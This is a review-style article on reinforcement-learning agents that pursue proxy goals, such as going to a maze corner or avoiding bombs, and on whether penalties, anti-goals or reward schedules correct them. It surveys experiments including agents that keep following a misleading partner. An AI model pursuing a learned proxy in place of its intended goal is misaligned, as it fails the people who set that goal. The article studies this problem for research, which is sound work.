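Turning into an arm is better than standing still only if the agent picks the right arm more than 60% of the time when p is 1.5, 80% when p is 4 and 98% when p is 49. But the agent can only learn what the sign means by turning into an arm and receiving the reward or the penalty. If it stops turning too early, it never becomes accurate enough to do better than standing still. Standing still is then a local optimum, meaning that small changes to the policy make it worse even though a much better policy exists.

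The risk is smaller if one arm is usually correct. When the target is on the right in 2% of episodes, always going left earns 0.98 − 0.02p, which stays above zero until the penalty p reaches 49. Reading the sign becomes the best policy once p exceeds 1.5, so the designer can choose from a wide range of penalties, although the agent may still settle on going left. When the target is equally often in each arm, always going left is no better than guessing and earns more than zero only if p is below 1. The designer doesn't need a penalty in that case, because even without one, reading the sign gains 0.5 and loses only 0.05.

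A step penalty also makes standing still less attractive. If the agent loses 0.01 per step, standing still for a full 500-step episode earns −5, and guessing remains better until p reaches about 11.

### Agents that learned to stay put

*First-Explore, then Exploit* (Norman and Clune, 2023) found the same trap in meta-reinforcement learning. There, an agent with a memory spends several episodes in one unfamiliar environment and tries to maximise its total reward across them. Its weights don't change during these episodes, so it has to learn in training how to explore a new environment.

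According to Norman and Clune, an agent can get stuck not exploring when exploration lowers reward at first and raises total reward only if the agent then reliably uses what it finds. An untrained agent can't do that, so exploring lowers its total reward and training makes exploration rarer. Without exploration, the agent never gets the experience it needs to learn to use its discoveries.

One test environment, Dark Treasure Rooms, is a grid in which the agent observes only its own coordinates. Hidden rewards lie at random places, each worth a random amount between −4 and 2, so stepping onto an unknown one yields −1 on average. Only a third are positive, but these are worth 1 on average, and the agent can return to them in every later episode. Each discovery therefore adds an average of about a third of a point per later episode, and the agent comes out ahead only if it exploits its discoveries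 in more than three later episodes.

Norman and Clune trained three established methods five times each on a task where the average discovery was worth −1. Over ten episodes, RL² and VariBAD hardly moved and earned an average of 0.2. HyperX, which adds a bonus for novel states and phases it out during training, mostly moved over squares it had already visited and earned −0.2. When the hidden rewards ranged from 0 to 2, so that the average discovery was worth +1, all three methods moved consistently and earned reasonable totals. Only the rewards differed, so this is fairly direct evidence that negative rewards can stop exploration. However, a version with an average of zero would have been needed to separate the effect of penalising exploration from the effect of not rewarding it.

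In a more complex maze, the agent could see three reward locations but couldn't tell which were good. Each had a 30% chance of being worth +1 and was otherwise worth −1. RL² and VariBAD learned to spin on the spot and earned zero in every evaluation of all five training runs. Four of the five HyperX runs also moved little.

The trap doesn't require negative rewards. Norman and Clune tested a row of slot machines in which the first always paid 0.5 and the others paid 0 on average, though some paid much more. In four of five runs, RL² learned to play only the first machine and earned exactly 50 over 100 plays. Norman and Clune's own method earned about 128. Trying another machine meant giving up 0.5 on average, the same as the difference between guessing and standing still in the T-maze at p = 2. When the first machine paid 0, RL² explored well.

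First-Explore trains two policies. The exploit policy learns to earn reward in the current episode. The explore policy learns to explore in ways that help the exploit policy do better in later episodes, regardless of the reward it earns itself. After training, the researchers choose how many episodes the agent should spend exploring before it switches to exploiting. First-Explore earned 2.0 in Dark Treasure Rooms and 0.47 in the maze, where perfect play would earn at most 0.64.

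With this solution, a penalty for dangerous behaviour has little effect on the explore policy, because that policy ignores negative rewards. Norman and Clune give the example of a robot chef that makes harmful mistakes while testing a recipe, and they suggest adding a separate safety penalty to the explore policy. A penalty for following a proxy would likewise influence only the exploit policy.

### Pommerman agents that stop placing bombs

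In Pommerman, a game based on the console game Bomberman, agents need bombs to win but risk a penalty when they use them. Four agents start in the corners of an 11-by-11 grid, behind wooden walls that only bombs can clear. A bomb explodes ten steps after an agent places it and kills any agent within range, including the one that placed it. Resnick, Eldridge and colleagues (2018) introduced the benchmark in *Pommerman* and warned that an agent can learn to avoid blowing itself up by never using bombs.

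Gao, Kartal and colleagues (2019), in *On Hard Exploration for Reinforcement Learning*, calculated the risk for an agent that places a bomb and then moves at random. On a typical starting board, the agent kills itself 38% to 46% of the time, depending on which corner it starts in. In the middle of an empty board, it kills itself 16% of the time. In one narrow corridor, only one of roughly two million action sequences is safe. At a 40% risk per bomb, an agent that needs eight bombs to reach an opponent has a 1.7% chance of surviving all eight. A loss gives −1, a draw 0 and a win 1, so an agent that places no bombs and survives until time runs out scores higher than one that blows itself up.

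The action counts in *Backplay* (2018) show that an agent with standard training stops using bombs as training proceeds. Kartal, Hernandez-Leal and colleagues describe this as common in *Safer Deep RL with Shallow MCTS* (2019), and say agents fail mainly because the skill they need is closely linked to negative reward.

Gao and colleagues trained PPO agents against opponents that never moved. The agents received small bonuses for destroying wood and 0.5 for killing an opponent, but they never succeeded in 5,000 rounds of 80 games. The researchers then added a module that checks whether the agent could still reach safety after each possible action and removes those that lead to certain death. With this module, PPO learned the task. The agent also won about 40% of its games against three copies of the benchmark's rule-based player, despite having trained only against motionless opponents.

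Kartal and colleagues instead had some of their 24 parallel training processes choose actions by a shallow search of possible futures, and trained the network to imitate those choices. On a smaller board with two players, the network learned faster and reached better policies than with the standard algorithm. When a single process did the searching, 75 simulated games per move worked better than 150, perhaps because faster searches gave the network more examples early in training.

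Both remedies leave the penalty in place and make an exploring agent less likely to incur it. In the T-maze calculation, they correspond to raising a above the threshold instead of lowering p. Neither study varied the size of the penalty. Death also ends the agent's chance of winning, so agents might avoid bombs somewhat even without a negative reward.

Penalties can also help agents explore when they apply to actions that are never useful. *Reward prediction for representation learning and reward shaping* (Hlynsson and Wiskott, 2021) describes a racing agent that loses reward for hitting walls. It learns to avoid collisions early, and can then explore more promising parts of the track. This is an illustration, not an experiment, but it suggests a distinction between hitting a wall, which never helps, and placing a bomb, which is dangerous only until the agent learns to retreat. Going to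 the corner of a maze is more like placing a bomb, because the cheese is sometimes there.

### How an anti-goal moves an agent off a local optimum

Trott, Zheng and colleagues (2019), in *Keeping Your Distance*, developed a reward that increases exploration by reducing the appeal of places where an agent tends to get stuck. In their tasks, the agent must reach a goal state g, which can change between episodes. The basic reward is 1 if the agent's final state s is within a small distance δ of the goal, and 0 otherwise. An untrained agent may never reach the goal by chance and so learn nothing from this reward. An obvious remedy is to replace the 0 with −d(s, g), where d is distance, so that the penalty is smaller when the agent ends closer to the goal.

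The distance reward creates a local optimum wherever the agent must move away from the goal to reach it. Suppose a wall separates the goal from a dead end 3 units away, and the way around passes a junction 5 units from the goal. An agent receives −3 for stopping in the dead end and −5 for stopping at the junction, so training favours the dead end even though the junction is on the route to the goal.

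Trott and colleagues add an anti-goal, written ḡ, which is a state that the agent should avoid. An agent that reaches the goal still receives 1. Otherwise, it receives

min[0, −d(s, g) + d(s, ḡ)].

If the dead end is the anti-goal and the junction is 4 units from it, stopping in the dead end still gives −3, but stopping at the junction now gives −5 + 4 = −1. Training therefore favours the junction, from which the agent can discover the rest of the route. The anti-goal works by reducing the distance penalty elsewhere, and the limit of zero ensures that moving away from it never gives as much reward as reaching the goal.

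A fixed anti-goal can create new local optima. Suppose a second dead end lies 6 units from the goal and 7 from the first. The formula gives a reward of min[0, −6 + 7] = 0 there, the highest available without reaching the goal, so an agent can get stuck there instead. Trott and colleagues acknowledge that a fixed anti-goal can be self-defeating in this way, and that the right choice of anti-goal varies with the environment, the goal and the learning algorithm.

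One method lets the agent's own behaviour determine the anti-goal. The agent makes two attempts from the same starting state, with the same goal and policy. The final state of each attempt serves as the anti-goal for the other. If the policy usually leads to a dead end, both attempts will usually end there, so the anti-goal will usually be there too. If the agent later gets stuck somewhere else, the anti-goal moves with it.

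The algorithm always trains on the attempt that ended farther from the goal. It trains on the closer attempt only if that attempt reached the goal or ended within a chosen distance ε of the other attempt. In the example, if one attempt ends in the first dead end and the other at the junction, the formula gives a reward of min[0, −3 + 4] = 0 for the dead end and −1 for the junction, so training on both would reinforce the dead end. If the algorithm leaves out the closer attempt, which ended in the dead end, it compares the −1 for the junction with the −3 that the agent receives when both attempts end in the dead end, so training favours the junction.

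When one attempt reaches the goal, the other attempt's anti-goal is at or near the goal. The two distances in the formula then almost cancel, so a failed attempt receives a reward of about 0. As the agent learns the task, the reward therefore returns to the original 1 for success and 0 for failure. Trott and colleagues call the method Sibling Rivalry.

They compared it with PPO using the plain distance reward and with two methods for learning from rare rewards. Hindsight experience replay (HER) learns from a failed attempt by treating the state it reached as if it were the goal. The intrinsic curiosity module (ICM) gives a bonus for outcomes that a separate model predicts badly. The maze entries below show how many of five training runs found the goal.

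| Task | PPO, distance reward | PPO with Sibling Rivalry | HER | ICM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point moving through a 2D maze | 0 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Simulated four-legged "ant" in a U-shaped maze | 0 | 5 | 3, none with a high success rate | 2 |
| Switching pixels on a 13×13 grid to match a picture | No progress | Learned the task | Learned quickly | Failed |
| Building a given structure in Minecraft | Stopped placing blocks | Built accurately | – | – |

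The pixel and Minecraft tasks show that a distance penalty can suppress a necessary action even when no wall blocks the way. Early in training, an agent switches pixels more or less at random, and switching one on usually makes the picture less like the target. PPO with the distance reward quickly learned not to switch pixels. In Minecraft, it stopped placing blocks within about 1,000 episodes. Sibling Rivalry prevented both failures. They resemble the Pommerman result, except that here the agent loses reward because the picture or structure looks less like the target.

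Trott and colleagues tested the method in corridors and U-shaped mazes of different lengths. In the longest corridor, it worked with every value of ε they tried, but in the longest U-shaped maze, success depended strongly on choosing ε carefully. The method also needs a distance measure and the ability to start two episodes with the same goal, which are easy to provide in a simulator but harder elsewhere.

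Hlynsson and Wiskott later objected that adding anti-goals could keep introducing new local optima, with no guarantee of a solution. Their criticism concerns anti-goals that experts choose by hand, so it applies most clearly to the fixed version that Trott and colleagues had already rejected. Moving anti-goals avoid creating a permanent new local optimum, but they still don't guarantee a solution. Trott and colleagues support the method with experiments and a hypothesis about how training behaves, and the shrinking range of workable ε values shows that it can still fail.

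Sibling Rivalry also wouldn't remove the fixed-location proxy if the cheese were always in the corner of the maze. Both attempts would end at the cheese and receive a reward of 1, so the anti-goal would have no effect. It could help only on levels where the cheese is elsewhere, by pushing the agent out of the corner when both attempts end there.

### When to introduce the extra reward

Hlynsson and Wiskott propose a shaping reward that fades to zero over training. They multiply it by (H − I)/H, where I is the number of episodes so far and H is the maximum number. A network learns to predict reward from data gathered by a randomly acting agent, and its prediction serves as the potential. They found shaping helpful in the largest of their test environments.

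Park, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *From Sparse to Dense*, tested the reverse order, which they compare to toddlers exploring freely before pursuing specific goals. Their agents first receive a sparse reward, given only for reaching the goal. Later, a potential-based term makes the reward dense by also rewarding them for approaching the goal and penalising them for moving away. This shaping leaves the best policy unchanged, so any benefit has to come from how the agent learns.

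The study compared four reward schedules: sparse throughout, dense throughout, sparse then dense, and dense then sparse. The two mixed schedules switched after about a twelfth, a sixth or a quarter of training. The table gives average scores over at least six runs, using the best switching time for each mixed schedule.

| Task | Sparse only | Dense only | Sparse, then dense | Dense, then sparse |
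|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lunar lander | 142.5 | 139.7 | 168.9 | 142.4 |
| Cart and pole with a moving target | 0.1 | 3.9 | 14.6 | 1.6 |
| Robot arm | 0 | 64.2 | 94.2 | 0 |
| Cross-shaped maze, goal 0 | 64.9 | 67.3 | 81.9 | 64.0 |
| Cross-shaped maze, goal 1 | 57.8 | 69.5 | 77.2 | 57.3 |
| Cross-shaped maze, goal 2 | 57.3 | 57.5 | 63.6 | 57.3 |
| Playroom maze | 17.5 | 18.9 | 25.8 | 17.6 |

The sparse-to-dense schedule scored highest on every task, but the comparison favours it because its score is the best of three versions, while the two unmixed schedules had one version each. The switching time mattered a great deal. On the robot arm, the two earlier switches scored about 65.6, barely above the dense reward alone. On the lunar lander, switching after a sixth of training scored 63.4, less than half the score of either unmixed schedule, with very large variation between runs. Park and colleagues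 conclude that the best time to switch is within the first third of training, but they tried nothing later than about a quarter, so their results don't rule out that a later switch would be better.

Delaying a proxy penalty could help for a similar reason. In the T-maze, the designer could start with no penalty and raise it as the agent gets better at reading the sign. An agent that picks the correct arm 60% of the time still gains from turning while p is below 1.5, and one that picks it 80% of the time gains while p is below 4. Park and colleagues didn't test such a schedule, and their shaping term rewarded progress towards the true goal instead of penalising a proxy.

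### Does wider exploration in training help in new environments?

Park and colleagues also tested their agents in changed surroundings. In a first-person maze built with ViZDoom, they trained agents with three wall textures and tested them with three new ones. In the cross-shaped maze, they trained agents on two goal locations and added a third for evaluation. The sparse-to-dense agents did best in both tests. Plots of the agents' paths also suggested that these agents explored in more directions than agents with the dense reward, though the researchers judged this partly by eye.

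They attribute the better generalisation partly to flatter minima. A minimum is flat if small changes to the network's weights barely increase its training loss. Their own measurements support this only weakly, and a flat minimum evidently doesn't ensure a good policy. On the robot arm, the agents with the sparse reward never succeeded, although their average sharpness was 0.09 (lower is flatter), compared with 0.61 for the best sparse-to-dense agents.

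The test with a new goal location is more relevant to proxy goals than the test with new wall textures, because an agent that had only learned to visit the two training locations would fail to find a third. New textures mainly test whether the agent can still navigate. Neither test included a proxy that had predicted the target perfectly in training.

If the cheese is always in the corner, wider exploration can't correct the agent's goal. An agent that wanders through the whole maze will learn to navigate from more places, but it will get the same reward whether it seeks the cheese or the corner.

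An agent that explores during training also won't necessarily explore afterwards. In Sibling Rivalry, the policy never observes the anti-goal, and the extra reward disappears as the agent learns to reach the goal. The trained agent goes to the goal it is given, but has no particular tendency to search when it doesn't know the way. Penalties in a new environment won't necessarily prompt a search either, as shown by the agent that kept following a misleading partner.

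Wider exploration can help an agent learn the right goal if some training episodes distinguish it from the proxy. Suppose the T-maze target is on the right in 2% of episodes and the agent ignores the sign. An agent that turns right 1% of the time finds the target there about once in 5,000 episodes, compared with once in 250 if it turns right 20% of the time. A conditional penalty provides a more frequent signal, because an agent that nearly always goes left incurs it about once in 50 episodes. In a maze with only two arms, the penalty also implies where the target was, but in a larger maze it indicates only that the corner was wrong, and the agent still has to find the cheese.

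## Do penalties make agents use the cue that marks the real goal?

A penalty for following a proxy makes that behaviour less rewarding but doesn't determine what the agent does instead. Suppose the sign in the T-maze shows an arrow, and that left-pointing arrows are always blue and right-pointing arrows always red. The target is often on the right, and the designer penalises every turn into the wrong arm. An agent that always goes left now does badly. An agent that follows the arrow's direction and an agent that responds only to its colour both avoid the penalty. No penalty on turns can distinguish between these two agents, because they turn the same way throughout training. They behave differently only when a new maze has, say, a red arrow pointing left. Here the penalty removes the proxy of always going left but may leave the agent relying on colour, which is a spurious cue.

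### The easier feature takes most of the learning

In such ties, networks tend to rely on the feature they learn faster. *Gradient Starvation* (2020) shows this with two classes of points in a plane. In one arrangement, no straight line separates the classes, and the network learns a boundary that uses both coordinates. When the points are shifted slightly so that horizontal position alone separates the classes, the network ignores vertical position. Longer training, several standard regularisers, another optimiser and another architecture didn't change this. This happens because training corrects a network in proportion to its errors. Once the network classifies an example correctly using one feature, that example provides little further correction, so the network doesn't learn the other feature.

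*On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced the term "gradient starvation" for a case in which one feature appears more often than another. The rarer feature identified its class perfectly, but the network didn't learn to confidently classify examples that contained only that feature. For one choice of parameters, it gave the right class a probability of at most 72%.

Both results concern classification, but the same thing happens in a simple policy-gradient model of the T-maze. The agent's preference for the correct arm is z = 3w₁ + w₂, where w₁ is the weight on colour, w₂ is the weight on direction, and the factor of 3 makes colour the stronger signal. The agent picks the correct arm with probability π = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). If the correct arm earns a reward of R and the wrong arm a penalty of p, the average return rises with w₁ at the rate 3π(1−π)(R + p) and with w₂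 at π(1−π)(R + p).

If both weights start at zero, w₁ is always three times w₂, so colour contributes nine times as much to z as direction does. When z reaches 5, colour contributes 4.5 and direction 0.5, and the agent is right 99.3% of the time. The factor π(1−π) has by then fallen from 0.25 to less than 0.007, so neither weight changes much after that. If the designer then paints a left-pointing arrow red, the agent follows its direction only 1.8% of the time. Both learning rates contain the same factor, R + p, so the penalty speeds up learning without changing the nine-to-one ratio.

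Psychologists call a similar effect in animals blocking. An animal that has learned to expect food after a light learns little about a tone that later accompanies the light. In the Rescorla–Wagner model, each cue has a strength, and a trial changes the strength of every cue present in proportion to the difference between the outcome and the sum of those strengths. If food counts as 1 and the light already has a strength of 1, the difference is zero and the tone gains no strength. A trial with the light but no food produces a difference of −1, which weakens the light and allows the tone to gain strength on later trials when food follows both cues. If the animal also receives a penalty of 1 on the trial without food, the difference is −2 and the light weakens more. In this model, a penalty can therefore increase later learning about a blocked cue, but only through trials in which the old cue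 appears without the reward.

### Colour or shape

Langosco and colleagues tested which of two features maze agents would follow when both always appeared together in training. They replaced the cheese with a yellow line, put it in random places and trained agents to reach it. When they then gave the agents a choice between a yellow gem and a red line, the agents reliably chose the gem, which suggests that they had learned to follow the colour rather than the shape.

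Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, found a flaw in this test. The game shrinks its picture before passing it to the agent, and in a sample of large mazes the line vanished about half the time and the gem 20% of the time. They built a simpler version with small mazes, no dead ends and pure colours, and trained more than 1,000 agents, varying only the random seed within each group. A trained agent took about 4 steps to reach an object, while a random agent took 96. They counted choosing an object 80% of the time as a full preference, because an agent heading for one object stepped on an invisible second object about 20% of the time.

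Most of the first 100 agents still preferred the yellow gem to a red line. But when the line was green, many preferred the line while others preferred the gem. The agents receive each picture as separate red, green and blue channels, and yellow is a mixture of red and green. Ramanauskas and Şimşek suggest that each agent learned to detect the target mainly through the red or the green channel, more or less by chance. A green line is invisible in the red channel, so an agent relying on that channel goes to the gem.

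This account explains much, but not all, of the behaviour. On a black background, how strongly an agent preferred green lines to red ones accounted for 56% of the variation in its preference between the yellow gem and the red line. The researchers also trained 100 agents to reach a red line, which is visible in only one channel, and expected them to make the same choice between a yellow line and a red gem. The agents split roughly evenly, and the researchers couldn't explain why.

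A penalty could easily replace one colour rule with another without making the agent care about shape. Suppose some training mazes contain only a yellow line, while others contain a red line that earns the reward and a yellow gem that incurs a penalty. An agent that prefers yellow does badly. An agent that goes to the object whose colour contains the least green does perfectly, because it takes the yellow line when it is alone and the red line otherwise. But that agent would also choose a red gem over a green line.

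Ramanauskas and Şimşek also looked for rare behaviour among 512 agents trained to reach a white line. One strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while remaining highly capable. Another did worse than a random agent when both lines had a single-channel colour. The researchers say such outliers occur on the order of 1 in 500. That figure is only a rough guide to how often a particular oddity occurs, because they found the outliers by searching many measurements for anything unusual. If it is about right, a researcher who trains ten agents with a penalty has a 2% chance of seeing such a case, and would need about 1,500 for a 95% chance.

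### Goals that persist from earlier training

A designer may notice a proxy only after the agent has learned it. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) studies how an earlier goal affects a later one. The agents moved through random 8×8 mazes and received a reward of 1 for reaching an object of a given colour and shape, and −0.1 for every other step. Brown and Young trained one agent on each of 12 objects, then retrained copies of each agent on each of eight objects. This gave 12 agents with one stage of training and 96 with two, each stage lasting 3 million steps.

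They tested every agent on all 276 pairs of 24 objects, with 100 episodes per pair. Some of the objects had a colour or shape that no agent had been trained to seek. To check whether each agent's choices were consistent, they gave every object a score for that agent, so that the probability of choosing one object over another depended only on the difference between their scores. Scores fitted to three quarters of an agent's pairs predicted which object it would choose more often in the remaining quarter, with an average accuracy of 89.73% when near-ties were left out. This average also covers 190 agents from further experiments. The agents therefore had fairly coherent preferences in situations that training had never covered, but the accuracy doesn't measure how well their training history predicts those preferences.

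Shape generally influenced the agents more than colour, but this varied. An agent trained on a red cross mainly sought crosses, while one trained on a red diamond mainly sought red objects. Crosses had the strongest influence of any feature, and black, the colour of the maze walls, had the weakest. Agents in the earlier maze preferred colour, so it seems unwise to assume that one kind of feature is always easier to learn.

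Agents often kept their preferences from the first stage after the second. An agent trained on a blue diamond and then on a red cross strongly preferred blue objects and diamonds, although neither feature was rewarded in the second stage. When the two goals shared a feature, the second stage strengthened the agent's preference for that feature, and the agent learned less about the new one. For example, an agent that had already learned to seek a different red object came to value the cross shape much less than an agent trained on the red cross from the start. Brown and Young compare this to gradient starvation and note that their model of it resembles the Rescorla–Wagner model and predicts blocking.

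In their model, an object's value is the sum of its features' values, and training on a goal adjusts those values until the goal's total reaches a fixed target, fitted at about 1.4. The table shows a simplified version in which all features start at zero and are equally easy to learn.

| Training | Red | Cross | Ring | Value of red cross | Value of red ring |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross only | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0 | 1.4 | 0.7 |
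| Red ring only | 0.7 | 0 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 1.4 |
| Red ring, then red cross | 1.05 | 0.35 | 0.7 | 1.4 | 1.75 |

After training on the red ring, the red cross already has a value of 0.7 because it is red. Its colour and shape share the remaining 0.7 equally, so the cross shape ends up with half the value it would have had without the earlier training. Nothing in the second stage lowers the ring's value, and the agent still slightly prefers its old goal.

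The full model has 57 adjustable numbers, shared by all 298 agents, and allows some features to be easier to learn than others. From an agent's training history alone, it correctly predicted 79.03% of clear preferences between two objects, or 87.71% on a measure that includes episodes in which the agent reached neither. A version that used only the last stage of training fitted much worse, with an average error of 0.204 compared with 0.151 for the full model. A version that used both stages but ignored their order had an error of 0.153. Earlier training therefore matters, but its order made only a small difference on average, and the order effects appeared when the two goals shared a feature.

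### Would a late penalty arrive too late?

These results suggest that a penalty introduced late in training could leave much of the old goal in place. They don't test this directly, because the second stage gave the agents no reason to avoid their earlier goal. Some of the additional agents trained with a distractor, an object other than the goal, but they weren't penalised for touching it. An agent that went to the distractor lost only 0.1 for each step of the detour. A penalty might weaken an old preference more than ordinary retraining does.

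The model gives some idea of how this could work. Suppose the goal is a red cross, the distractor is a red ring, and choosing the ring incurs a penalty p. Brown and Young didn't include this penalty, but it is easy to add. The table gives the rate at which training would change each feature's value if the agent is equally likely to reach the cross, the ring or neither. It assumes a reward of 1 and equally learnable features, and leaves out the term that keeps the agent's choices somewhat random.

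| Feature | No penalty | p = 1 | p = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | +0.11 | 0 | −0.11 |
| Cross | +0.22 | +0.33 | +0.44 |
| Ring | −0.11 | −0.33 | −0.56 |

The penalty speeds up learning about shape, because the two objects differ in shape. It also stops the agent from learning to value red, which they share. At p = 2, red loses value, but the cross shape gains enough that the total value of the red cross still rises at a rate of 0.33, the same as without a penalty. The value of the red ring falls at a rate of 0.67. Other red objects lose value too, although the agent was never penalised for touching them.

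Suppose the designer introduces the penalty after the agent has learned to choose the ring 98% of the time, the cross 1% and neither 1%. With p = 1, the ring loses value at a rate of about 0.03, and the cross gains value at about 0.02. Both rates were 0.33 when the agent had no preference. The late penalty still helps, since both rates would be about 0.01 without it. But the agent learns about the cross slowly because it so rarely tries it.

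This is a reason to include distinguishing episodes from the start, even if the designer raises the penalty gradually so that the agent doesn't learn to stand still. Brown and Young didn't test such a schedule, and they trained only one agent per sequence of goals, with one algorithm and one network design.

### A penalty that the agent sees but doesn't act on

In the misleading-partner experiment by Shah and colleagues, the agent kept following its partner to the wrong spheres although it could observe the negative reward. During training, the partner had sometimes dropped out partway through an episode, so the agent had learned to remember the correct order and continue alone. In the test, the misleading partner stayed for the whole episode. The researchers contrast this result with a capability failure, in which the agent got stuck in one place after they flipped its view upside down.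 With the misleading partner, it still navigated skilfully around obstacles.

The network's weights no longer change during the test, so negative reward is only another number in the agent's observations. Whether the agent responds by leaving its partner depends on what it learned to do with such observations in training.

Shah and colleagues would have liked the agent to notice the negative reward after following its partner to a wrong sphere, and then begin to explore for itself. Training gave it little reason to learn that response, because the partner was always right. If the agent lost reward while the partner was there, it had probably strayed from the partner's path, and the best response may well have been to follow more closely.

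Training must include some misleading partners for leaving after a penalty to earn more than always following. Suppose an episode has ten visits, each worth 1 if correct and −1 if wrong, and the partner is misleading in a fraction m of episodes. An agent that always follows earns 10 − 20m on average. An agent that follows until its first penalty, then leaves and earns nothing for the rest of the episode, averages 10(1 − m) − m, or 10 − 11m. If m is zero, the two agents earn the same. If m is 0.1, leaving after a penalty earns 8.9 compared with 8, even though the agent never works out the correct order.

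The penalty then becomes a cue that this partner is unreliable. Shah and colleagues report a similar proposal from the agent's developers, who suggested training with a wider range of partners so that the agent learns whom to copy. Similarly, if a maze agent enters an empty corner after training, a 5-point penalty will not make it look elsewhere unless it observes the penalty and has learned in training to respond by searching.

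### Penalties for the wrong object or the wrong place

The most direct test would be to train otherwise identical agents with and without a penalty for touching the wrong object or entering the wrong arm, then measure how much each relied on the cue. None of the experiments discussed here makes that comparison.

*Dynamic Reinforcement Learning for Actors* (Shibata, 2025) comes close in one respect, because its memory task penalises agents for going to the right place too early. The agent moves in a square field, 20 units on each side, and has to visit one circular area before another. It can see its own position but not the two areas. A separate signal switches on only while it is in the first area, so the agent has to remember whether it has been there. It gets a reward of 0.8 for reaching the second area after the first, and loses 0.03 for every step it spends in the second area before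 then. An agent that waited there for 100 steps would lose 3, nearly four times the reward.

Agents trained with Shibata's new method succeeded in 36 of 40 runs, and successful agents learned to visit the areas in the correct order from various starting points. A conventional method with the same penalty succeeded in only about 40% of runs, but adding one part of the new method raised its successes to 36 as well. These results show that success with the same penalty can depend heavily on the learning method, but since every version included the penalty, they don't show whether it made agents more likely to use the signal. The penalty also wasn't needed to make the correct order the best policy, because going straight to the second area earned nothing even without it.

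An agent that uses a cue may still rely on location. Hawes and Nolan (2026), in *High-rank connectivity scaffolds support precision and generalisation in recurrent neural networks*, trained agents to stop in a reward zone that was always at the same point on a track. A signal marked the zone in half of the trials, and in the others the agents had to track how far they had moved. The researchers then fixed the part of a trained agent's network activity that represented location. When the fixed values corresponded to a place far from the zone, the agent didn't stop in the zone even if the signal was on, because it responded to the signal only when its internal estimate of location also put it near the zone.

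This agent had learned to use both the cue and the location, and a test with the zone in its usual place wouldn't have shown how much its response to the cue depended on location. In a two-dimensional version of the task, a wrong stop carried a penalty of 0.01, the same as any other step, while completing the task gave a reward of 100. A larger penalty for wrong stops could make an agent more careful about stopping, but as long as the cue and the location agreed in training, the agent could avoid the penalty by stopping only when it saw the cue in the usual location. If the zone then moved, such an agent might see the cue and fail to stop.

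## Do penalised agents pursue the right goal in new mazes and levels?

No published study appears to have penalised maze agents for going to the corner when the cheese was elsewhere and then tested them in new mazes with the cheese moved. *Spurious Tool Use* (2026) reports the closest direct test of a reward against shortcuts, using language models that choose when to call a tool. The evidence for mazes and platform games is indirect. One study gave maze agents a learned reward that may have penalised visits to the corner. Others either changed the levels but not the reward, or derived several candidate goals and chose among them.

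### A reward learned from a language model's preferences

Nait El Barj and Sautory (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback to Counteract Goal Misgeneralization*, come closest to penalising the fixed-location proxy. In the Procgen maze, they placed the cheese at random within an upper right region and varied the region's size from 1 to 10. In the test, the cheese could be anywhere. For each region size, they trained one agent on the ordinary reward for 75 million steps. They trained a second agent the same way but replaced its reward after two thirds of the steps.

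They first recorded 300 of the second agent's attempts. They wrote out each maze as a grid of numbers and each path as a list of coordinates, then asked OpenAI's language model GPT-4 Turbo how the agent might fail in other settings. 80% of the answers mentioned that training didn't separate the cheese from its location. The answer they print lists eight possible problems, including this one, larger mazes and fake cheeses. They pursued only the problem of the cheese's location.

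The researchers then generated mazes with the cheese anywhere and recorded the agent in 158 of them, stopping each attempt after 50 steps. The agent reached the cheese in 46% of these mazes. The researchers formed 1,800 pairs of attempts and asked GPT-4 Turbo which attempt in each pair was better, given that the agent should reach the cheese and generalise to other mazes. GPT-4 Turbo chose the attempt listed second more often than the first (56% of pairs against 43%), so they asked about every pair in both orders and averaged the answers.

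They then trained a reward model, a network that scores each move, to predict these preferences. If the moves in two attempts have total scores of S₁ and S₂, the predicted probability that GPT-4 Turbo prefers the first is

e^(S₁) / (e^(S₁) + e^(S₂)).

On pairs held back from training, the reward model's clear preferences agreed with GPT-4 Turbo's at least 95% of the time. But it detected only about half of GPT-4 Turbo's clear preferences and treated many of the others as ties.

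Finally, the agent went back to its original mazes, with the cheese still near the corner, and trained on the reward λ × (learned score) + (1−λ) × (ordinary reward). In the full method λ is 1, so the agent trains only on the learned score.

### Results by size of the cheese region

With the full method, the agents still reached the maximum reward of 10 on their training mazes at every region size. On mazes with random cheese, they earned more than the ordinary agents at sizes 2 to 7 and 9, and about the same at other sizes. The gain was largest at size 4 and shrank for larger regions, where the ordinary agents already found the cheese more often.

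At size 1, the method made no difference, because the agent never meets an empty corner in training. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) proves a general version of this point for two goals with the same optimal policies in every training situation. If training can produce any capable agent that does best on the training reward, it can produce one that pursues the proxy. The proof does not establish how likely this is.

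When Nait El Barj and Sautory set λ to 0.5, the gain disappeared for regions smaller than 4. They suggest that the learned penalties were too mild and infrequent to compete with the ordinary reward. The discount factor may help explain why the ordinary reward did so little by itself. If the region is four squares wide and the passages are direct, the cheese is at most six squares from the corner. An agent that checks the corner first and then walks back makes a detour of up to 12 steps, which reduces a reward of 10 to 9.88 when γ = 0.999. A learned reward that gave the detour a low score could make a much larger difference.

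Nait El Barj and Sautory attribute their success to such a penalty, which they say encourages exploration and better use of cues, but the experiment doesn't establish this. For two attempts of equal length, preferences determine only the difference between the scores. A score of 3 for going to the cheese and 0 for going to the corner predicts the same 95% preference as scores of 0 and −3. The reward model may instead have learned a bonus for approaching the cheese. The researchers report neither its scores for visits to an empty corner nor how much the agents explored.

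Nait El Barj and Sautory also don't compare their method with the obvious alternative of continuing to train on the new mazes with the ordinary reward. They rule this out by assuming that the designer can't change the training mazes or has no reward function for the new ones. In their experiment, however, they could generate the new mazes, and the game registers exactly when the agent reaches the cheese. GPT-4 Turbo correctly judged whether the agent reached the cheese in 77 of 100 sample paths, where guessing would have got about 50 right. It could solve only 10% of mazes itself, all of which needed three moves or fewer. They see this gap as promising because it suggests that a model can supervise a task it can't perform. That would matter most in tasks where no program can check the result.

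The paper doesn't state how many training runs each comparison is based on, but chance alone is unlikely to explain seven improvements and no declines. However, the agent received some indirect information about the test, because the reward model was trained on mazes with the cheese in random places.

### Choosing levels by regret

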